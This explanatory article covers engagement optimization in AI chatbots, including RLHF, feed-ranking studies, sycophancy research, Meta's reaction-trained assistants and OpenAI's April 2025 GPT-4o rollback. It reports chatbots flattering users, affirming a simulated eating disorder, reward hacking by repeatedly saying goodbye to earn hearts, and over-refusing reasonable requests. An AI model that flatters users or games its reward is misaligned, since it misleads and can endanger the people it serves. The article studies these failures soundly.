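# Engagement optimization in AI chatbots

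## User feedback as a training target, and the precedent of social-media feeds

Engagement optimization in AI chatbots means training a chatbot, or choosing between versions of it, based on what users do and say they like, such as whether they click a thumbs-up, keep chatting or come back the next day. Engagement is how often, how long and how intensively people use a product. Social-media companies have ranked their feeds by this kind of data for years, and critics say this filled the feeds with material that people react to and later regret. They fear that a chatbot trained the same way will become sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests, and that some users will come to depend on it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much.

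### How developers train a chatbot after pre-training

A chatbot begins as a language model, which developers train on an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text. After this stage, called pre-training, the model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations so that it responds in the form of an assistant.

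The next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the chatbot on people's preferences. Paid raters compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a score *r*. A common method assumes that raters prefer response A to response B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a response scoring one point higher should win about 73% of the time. The method adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' actual choices. The chatbot then produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data.

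The score is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what developers want. If a feature of a response raises the score without making the response better, training will tend to produce more of that feature. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In ordinary RLHF, raters follow written guidelines. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in the Meta paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, object that these raters may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. The objection is reasonable, since a rater judging advice about a rented flat does not have to live with the result. But guidelines can also require raters to check facts or to accept that a refusal was right. Users have no such duty and often can't judge whether an answer is correct, since many of them asked because they did not know. Their feedback also differs in form, because a thumbs-up rates a single response without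 comparing it to another. A reward model trained on these clicks therefore estimates the probability that a response will get a thumbs-up.

### Ratings, continued conversation and retention

A user-feedback signal is any data from ordinary users that a company uses to train or select a model. The most familiar signals are ratings, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks or emoji reactions. Ratings are convenient for training because each applies to a single response, but few people leave them. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's assistant receive a heart.

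Using continued conversation as feedback requires no extra effort from users, and every session provides some data. But the signal is hard to interpret. People may write again because the response absorbed them or because it was wrong, and someone who came with a task and leaves after one message may be satisfied.

Retention, meaning whether users come back after a set time such as a day or a week, is the measure most closely tied to the company's revenue. It is also the hardest to train on, because no single response accounts for a person's return a week later.

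Companies want user feedback partly because it is free, unlike expert ratings, and a product with millions of users gathers a great deal of it even when only one message in a thousand draws a reaction. Feedback also predicts whether users return. In a regression on Meta AI users, Han and colleagues found that a rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These are correlations, and people who already liked the product may have been more likely both to rate it well and to return. Although a heart can look like a pure measure of satisfaction, the Meta researchers gave its link to retention as one reason for training on it.

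### How feeds rank by predicted engagement

A recommender system is software that decides which posts or videos a person sees and in what order. It gathers candidate items and predicts how likely the user is to click, reply to, share or keep watching each one. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has set, adds up the results for each item and sorts the items by their totals. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten types of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025).

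Ranking of this kind relies on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question this assumption with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The same conclusion would probably have been right if the guest had emptied a bowl of salad.

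Their model splits the user into an impulsive side and a reflective side, and treats the reflective side's wishes as what the user really wants. The user takes in items one at a time. After each item the reflective side remains interested with probability *q*. While its interest lasts, an item brings an average value *v*, and every item costs *W*, the worth of whatever else the user could have done with the time. Each item also has a probability *p* of hooking the impulsive side, in which case the user goes on to the next one regardless. The authors call *p* "moreishness". Once the reflective side has had enough, further items bring nothing and still cost *W*, but the user can leave only when an item fails to hook. The expected number of items in a visit is

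1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected net value to the user is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net value would be negative, the user stays away altogether. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
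| As hard to put down as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

A company that logs session length sees the same increase, from five items per visit to eight, whether the content has become more interesting or just harder to put down. The user gains in the first case but loses more than half of the benefit in the second. If the company can vary only moreishness (how hard the content is to put down), the setting that produces the longest visits leaves the user with no benefit. A slightly higher setting makes the user quit "cold turkey", with no warning in the session data.

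Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants to make its users happy, so their result does not depend on greed. They also show that when content that makes people want more is also more valuable to them, a moderate amount of it leaves users better off. Their theoretical work establishes that session length cannot be used to determine whether users are better or worse off, but not how often real platforms leave them worse off.

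### What audits of real feeds have found

Milli and colleagues tested for the gap on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. For comparison, they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw the two sets mixed together in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

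The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17. When asked whether they wanted the tweets, participants rated the ranked selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower than the chronological ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own A/B tests, which compare how randomly chosen users respond to different versions of a product, had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. People's use of the feed therefore diverged from their considered wishes, mainly on political tweets.

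The researchers also re-sorted the same tweets by what each person said they wanted. Anger, partisanship and political hostility all fell, but partisanship and hostility fell almost entirely because the new selection had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Sorting by what people say they want therefore has its own bias, toward the reader's side. The audit also covered only one platform at one time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

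How well a feed matches its users' values can depend on which behavior the company counts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (a mean correlation of 0.30). Posts that the ranking moved up had a weak negative correlation with their values (−0.15), which was more negative for Democrats than for Republicans. The researchers suspect that replies explain this. People like and repost what they agree with but often reply to argue, and X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The researchers have not tested that explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement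 came from only 149 people.

Facebook had a similar problem with emoji reactions. From 2017 its ranking counted each one, including "angry", as worth five likes, on the theory that posts drawing many reactions kept people engaged, according to internal documents described in The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* reports that a staff member warned this could favor controversial posts. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that internal research in 2018 linked angry reactions to misinformation and low-quality news, and that Facebook eventually cut their weight to zero. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that users chose "love" some 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the extra weight mostly promoted posts people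 loved. This is a fair objection to the claim that the weighting mainly spread anger, but it doesn't address the link between angry reactions and misinformation or low-quality news.

### Whether a system can change what its users want

A further claim is that a system may change what users want, not just misread it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) observe that some tastes are easier to serve than others, because more content exists for them or because people who hold them behave more predictably. Reinforcement learning can train a recommender to maximize engagement over a long period instead of at the next click. If showing certain items now moves a person towards an easily served taste, that increases later engagement, so training will favor showing them even if no one intends this. An engagement measure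 also won't reveal the problem, because a user whose tastes have been overwritten counts as a success if they keep clicking.

The team demonstrated this with simulated users. A recommender trained for long-run engagement reached an engagement score of 7.49, against 5.71 for one that looked only one step ahead. When the researchers judged the same recommendations by users' original tastes, the long-run system scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. Adding a penalty for shifting tastes raised the long-run system's score on the original tastes to 6.21 and lowered its engagement to 5.28. The short-sighted system also shifted users' tastes, but less. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting that would expose the incentive, in which users became more predictable when their tastes moved into certain regions. They also note that nobody had yet measured how much of this happens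 in practice.

Experiments on real feeds give some idea of how much ranking affects people, at least in politics. In the largest, run with Meta around the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues switched a random sample of consenting users to a chronological feed (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). The study included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). The switched users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly over about three months.

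This is serious evidence against the idea that ranking strongly shapes political opinion, though two later papers narrow it. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment, some of them meant to rank unreliable news lower, so the comparison group did not have the usual feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the ranking off did not change political attitudes, much as on Facebook. But among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching it on raised engagement and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations.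 The ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, many of them conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after the ranking was switched off, so an experiment that only removes the ranking would miss this kind of effect.

Neither study found a change in affective polarization, which is how coldly people feel towards the other party. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) did report a change, in a ten-day experiment that moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users. Ranking can evidently shift some attitudes by small amounts. None of these experiments tested whether a deployed system steers people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, and the evidence for that claim is still the simulation.

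### Court findings on addictive design

Courts have begun to examine overuse, which the political experiments hardly address. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent in the design or operation of their platforms and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming a young woman (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). The jury awarded $6 million: $3 million in compensation, and punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Mealey's, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).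 A $375 million verdict against Meta in New Mexico, delivered a day before the Los Angeles one, concerned child safety. The Los Angeles jury considered one plaintiff and the products as a whole, so the verdict does not establish how much of the harm came from ranking by engagement.

### Where a chatbot differs from a feed

The comparison with social-media feeds holds best for the training target. When a company trains a chatbot on user feedback, it records user behavior, builds a model to predict that behavior, and uses the predictions to adjust the product, as feed companies do. Like them, it can measure use far more easily than benefit. People can also keep seeking more responses, as they do posts, even when they would rather stop.

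The products themselves differ more. A feed selects from existing items, so it cannot show a post praising the reader's business plan unless someone has written one. A chatbot writes a new response for one person, based on that person's own words. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that no party host can bioengineer chips to maximize how many the guests eat, but that a platform comes close by choosing from a vast amount of content. A chatbot can tailor what it offers without having existing content to choose from.

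Training a chatbot on user feedback is also likely to produce a different fault from ranking a social-media feed. On X, a furious reply to a stranger counts in the post's favor. People who rate a chatbot are judging something addressed to them and would presumably give an insulting response a thumbs-down, so the pressure is probably towards agreement and praise more than towards outrage. The findings on political hostility therefore carry over poorly to chatbots, but the gap between what people click and what they want on reflection may carry over well.

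A feed also tailors its ranking to each user, while a reward model trained on pooled reactions changes one chatbot for everybody, including the great majority who never click a reaction. But user feedback need not be the only training target. When Meta trained a chatbot on heart reactions, it kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

Chatbots are also harder for outside researchers to study than feeds. Researchers could compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which anyone could collect on Twitter. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is the same model without the training on user feedback, and usually only the company has that.

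## How training on user reactions changes a chatbot

If people sometimes rate an agreeable answer above a true one, training on their feedback will tend to make a chatbot more sycophantic. Researchers have used public collections of ratings to test whether people do this, and Meta and a smaller company, Chai Research, have published experiments on their own users.

### Whether people prefer agreement to truth

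In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 comparisons that crowd-workers had made for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbots. They had GPT-4 describe how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these differences. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

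The team also had crowd-workers choose between two responses to a user's misconception, one that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed persuasively. The workers, who could not look anything up, tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. On the hardest ones, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time. The researchers had picked each agreeing response as the best of 4,096 attempts, so these responses were unusually convincing.

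*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reported mixed results on training. Choosing the response that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, from up to 32 candidates, reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy measured. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. It had shown some sycophancy before reinforcement learning began.

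A newer paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), also found a weak overall preference for agreement. It counted how often the preferred response was the more agreeable of a pair and subtracted how often it was the less agreeable. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena (a public site where users compare models), and 1.5 in a dataset from annotators in five countries. Much of this preference came from cases where the user was right.

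The datasets diverged when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a wrong judgment about a quarrel. Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points and Anthropic's crowd-workers by 3.4, while the five-country annotators favored the less agreeable one by 2.3. This matters for user feedback because Chatbot Arena's voters most resemble a product's ordinary users. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and the models compared, so differences between the groups of voters may not explain the gap.

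### How training amplifies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a preference in the ratings makes the trained chatbot more sycophantic. They start from standard RLHF, which penalizes the chatbot for drifting from the starting model. With perfect optimization, each response's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(βr), where *r* is its reward score and β measures how strongly training favors high scores.

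For a prompt containing a false belief, the possible responses fall into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Their result then implies that

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average e^(βr) of agreeing responses) / (average e^(βr) of correcting responses).

Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and every agreeing response scores one point higher than every correcting one. Training with β = 1 raises agreement to about 40%, and β = 2 raises it to about 65%. If correcting responses score one point higher instead, the same training makes agreement rarer. Training weights each response by e^(βr), where r is its score, so the highest scores have a disproportionate effect. When β is large, a few flattering responses with very high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average.

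The researchers tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring response from a larger number of candidates increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. The theory assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimization, so it predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

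Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when people rate answers to their own prompts than when independent raters judge them. Someone with a mistaken belief is less likely than an independent rater to reward an answer that corrects it, and chatbot users who click thumbs-up are rating answers to their own messages. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture, but that comparison was not designed to test it.

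Models can also become sycophantic before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of training. Once fine-tuned on example conversations, the models already had sycophancy scores at least 92% as high as their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

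Different kinds of sycophancy may arise at different stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Every model that had only been through pre-training shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Abandoning a correct answer merely because the user objected was largely absent in these models, but appeared in every model that had gone through later training.

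Sycophancy in a finished chatbot is therefore weak evidence that its developer trained it on user reactions. Comparing versions of one model that differ only in that training provides better evidence, and Meta has made such a comparison.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a response from Meta's assistant would receive a heart. Because hearts are rare, they assembled a million examples in which 10% of the responses had one. Each example contained the response, the user's latest message and up to ten earlier turns. The model was fairly good at ranking responses by their chance of receiving a heart, but poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. It also tended to give justified refusals low scores, because users seldom reward a refusal.

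The team then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3, Meta's language model. All three were trained with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, both scored by reward models trained on expert ratings. The weight on predicted hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

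| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe responses on safety tests | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to about 1,100 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the other. The margin of error for the moderate version's gain is about 1% to 19%. This range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts.

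Han and colleagues describe the helpfulness losses as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. If the scores follow the usual formula for converting score differences into preferences, a gap of 0.25 means a rater would choose the baseline's response over the aggressive version's about 56% of the time.

The most visible change was in tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The experiment showed that a deployed chatbot became warmer, but the team did not report whether it agreed more with users' mistakes, which is sycophancy in the strict sense.

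The chatbot also learned to say goodbye. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes closed conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, then said it again after each further message.

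This is reward hacking, but it runs counter to the usual fear that training on feedback will keep people talking. A company that rewards hearts gets more of whatever precedes a heart, which here included goodbyes that ended the conversation. Rewarding time spent would presumably have penalized those goodbyes. The effect of training on "engagement" therefore depends on which user-feedback signal the company chooses.

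### How a small weight can change the winning response

An invented and simplified example shows how the weight on hearts matters. Suppose that a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and that training scores each possible reply by

R = 0.7H + 0.3S + wL,

where *H* is helpfulness, *S* is safety, *L* is the predicted appeal to users and *w* is the weight on that appeal. A candid reply has H = 0.8, S = 0.9 and L = 0.2. A flattering one is slightly less helpful and much more appealing, with H = 0.7, S = 0.9 and L = 0.8.

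| Weight *w* | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The two replies tie when 0.83 + 0.2w = 0.76 + 0.8w, so w, the weight on appeal, is about 0.12. Above that weight, training favors the flattering reply, even though helpfulness still counts for far more in the formula. A small weight on appeal is enough because the replies differ little in helpfulness and a great deal in appeal.

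Meta's actual training used a separate set of prompts for each reward instead of adding the three scores together for each response, and the effects combined in the one model being trained. Han and colleagues suggest that a future version could reward predicted hearts only when a response also scores high on helpfulness. In the example, a minimum helpfulness of 0.75 would rule out the flattering reply however much weight predicted hearts were given. This protection would depend on flattering replies getting low helpfulness scores.

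### Training for continued use

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, had already tried choosing responses to keep users chatting. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained reward models to predict whether a user would keep chatting and whether they would ask for a different response. The chatbot drafted four responses to each message and the app displayed the one with the highest score, so the chatbot needed no retraining.

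The signal that lengthened conversations the most did not raise retention the most. Over thirty days, a model that predicted whether the user would continue the conversation made conversations 23.6% longer and raised retention by 12.1%. A model that predicted whether the user would accept the response without asking for another made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. Combining the two signals raised retention the most, by 30.3%. Users seem to have come back partly because they got fewer responses they disliked, which is less troubling than coming back because they were unable to stop.

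Meta later pursued engagement on a much larger scale with the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) say the goal is to improve engagement, which they divide into breadth and depth. Breadth is how regularly the average user is active during a test week, and depth is how much people use the product if they use it at all.

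For each new version, trained annotators judged which responses were more engaging, and Meta trained the main reward model on their choices. Other models predicted how users would react. After training the chatbot, Meta ran a seven-day A/B test against the version then in use. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

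Some of these gains have innocent explanations. Letting users ask for images raised breadth by 1.7%. Over the whole project, the chatbot went from refusing over 20% of reasonable requests in user prompts to refusing under 5%, and people may well return more often to a chatbot that refuses less. The share of responses with a positive tone also rose, from about 45% to 60%. Breadth and depth can't separate the effects of better service from those of flattery or habit, for the same reason that session length couldn't in the model of the potato-chip eater.

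The exception was version 12, which left breadth almost unchanged and lowered depth by 2.9%, although the reward model had predicted a clear success. On prompts from users, the reward model scored version 12's response above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50–65% for successful releases. On Meta's internal test conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. The chatbot had overfitted, because it had learned to satisfy quirks of the reward model that did not reflect what users wanted, and its use of emojis had jumped. Optimizing harder for a proxy of engagement can evidently reduce engagement, and Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

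Nie and colleagues concluded that models of user signals were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often give a thumbs-up to a chatbot's final answer but not to its clarifying questions, so a model trained on these clicks favors long answers over questions. Users also tend to click at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. Other Meta users had similarly reacted to goodbyes with hearts. Because the share of positive reactions varies between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, a reward model can predict reactions well from the activity alone, regardless of the quality of the response. Users' satisfaction with earlier turns can also distort its scores.

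Meta still used two of these models, one to predict whether a user would continue the conversation and the other to predict a thumbs-up. They helped rank responses for use as training examples, which limits how far the chatbot can exploit their errors. Meta's assessment of its own product counts against the idea that firms can get a compelling chatbot simply by maximizing clicks. It is less reassuring about engagement as a goal, because Meta kept that goal and pursued it with annotators' judgments and A/B tests.

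### Selection by A/B test

A company can also favor retention without rewarding it in training. Suppose a developer trains a series of updates for accuracy, speed or tone, tests each on a sample of users, and releases only those that users return to more often. The released versions will tend to be better at bringing people back, whatever the developer trained them for.

Testing ten chatbot updates and releasing only those that raise retention would add about 4% to retention on average, if updates are as likely to lower retention as to raise it, their effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, and the tests measure those effects perfectly. Under the same assumptions, releasing all ten would on average add nothing. The 4% gain could come from more useful answers or from flattery.

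Companies can also use A/B tests to choose a training method. Meta switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm for its characters after the new one increased breadth by 1.52% in a test. Both algorithms used the same reward model, so Meta chose how to train later versions based on users' measured behavior.

Each test of an update provides very little information, because its result is a single decision to release or reject the update. A company that tests a hundred updates a year makes only a hundred such decisions, whereas Meta's training run with heart reactions involved on the order of a million choices among four candidate responses. Release decisions are therefore very unlikely to produce an elaborate strategy for keeping users unless something else in training has already produced much of it.

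The objection is strong against the claim that A/B tests alone could make a chatbot manipulative, but weaker when other training has already made a candidate version sycophantic, because a single favorable test can then lead a company to release that version to everyone. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o after a test in which users seemed to like it.

Companies can also choose between versions of a chatbot by predicting users' reactions, without waiting for a live test. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's assistant, the heart model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users later gave. Han and colleagues propose using such scores to block releases that would please users less, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. A company could then screen many more versions than it could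 test on the public. But they caution that retention is much harder to predict than hearts, so a company selecting for retention would still depend largely on live tests.

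## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and some complained at once that it had become absurdly flattering. When one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). That New York Times report is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", in an exchange that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg.

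Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The company published a short explanation that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the longer one, OpenAI acknowledged that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

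### OpenAI's account of the training

GPT-4o's reinforcement learning combined several rewards, including ones for whether a response was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave). The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. Its other changes included some meant to make better use of fresher data and the chatbot's memory of users.

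In its May 2 account, OpenAI said it believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", but it did not say what that signal was. It added that user feedback can favor agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI had been blunter in its first explanation, saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

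Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it separately, but changes that look fine separately can still cause a fault when combined. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the primary reward scores a candid reply 0.10 points above a flattering one, and that three changes each shift the balance 0.04 points towards flattery. The candid reply still leads by 0.06 with one change and by 0.02 with two, but with all three the flattering reply leads by 0.02. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time would see nothing wrong. Removing any one of the three would put the candid reply back in the lead, so each could appear to be the cause.

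### The decision to release

User approval also influenced which version OpenAI released. Engineers had built many candidates for the April update, and the company ran A/B tests on some users with the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Staff came to call the best performer HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. By then, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for the company.

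Before a release, OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tries out the candidate in what the company calls a "vibe check". The team found that HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going, and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released HH anyway. It later wrote that it had done so "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model" and that this was the wrong decision.

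In both accounts, staff noticed something that the measurements did not detect, but the accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests were unlikely to catch the update's sycophancy. The safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had also trained the update towards responses that earn a thumbs-up, then compared it with other versions in an A/B test partly by counting thumbs-up clicks. That made the A/B test a poor check on the new reward, because if users reward flattery, both the training and the test will favor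 it.

A dedicated test for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI was working on its own tests but had not yet added them to its release process.

### Earlier training on users' choices

OpenAI had relied on user preferences well before April 2025. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes tensions between the company's research and its pursuit of popularity. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces the report's account of how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. OpenAI trained the model on a distillation of these choices, a method staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

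People who worked on the model told the Journal that early versions trained heavily this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. But one version that OpenAI entered anonymously on LM Arena, the public comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena, did far better than expected. Engineers therefore kept using these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. One person who worked on the model said the approach produced a "'wow' bump" in daily users.

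That remark is the only public indication of how much LUPO raised usage, and it comes from an unnamed source. ChatGPT was also growing quickly for other reasons. The LM Arena results are better evidence, since voters did not know which model they were rating. They show that training on user choices made GPT-4o more appealing without making it noticeably more capable, as one would expect if some of the appeal came from its conversational manner.

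### How far user feedback explains the flattery

OpenAI has not published an ablation, an experiment that retrains the model with one change removed to see what difference it made, so outsiders can't tell how much of HH's flattery came from the thumbs-up reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after the rollback, several teams at OpenAI examined what had gone into HH and concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This finding is the closest substitute for an ablation and a firmer diagnosis than the one OpenAI published, but the method behind it is not public.

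The system prompt is another possible cause. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for extracting system prompts, posted what he said were the versions from before and after the fix. The older version included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe", according to Fortune (2025). Such an instruction could encourage agreement. OpenAI's first correction was a change to the prompt, as The Algorithmic Bridge also noted, and the company said the change quickly reduced much of the harm. But a new prompt can suppress behavior learned in training, so the fix could have worked even if the old prompt did not cause the problem. OpenAI also replaced the model the next day, which suggests that the prompt was not the whole explanation. Because Pliny compared only the prompts from before and after the fix, his evidence does not show whether the instruction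 was new in April.

OpenAI restored a version from late March that staff called GG. It did not go back further because that would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. If the thumbs-up reward arrived only with HH, it cannot explain GG's sycophancy.

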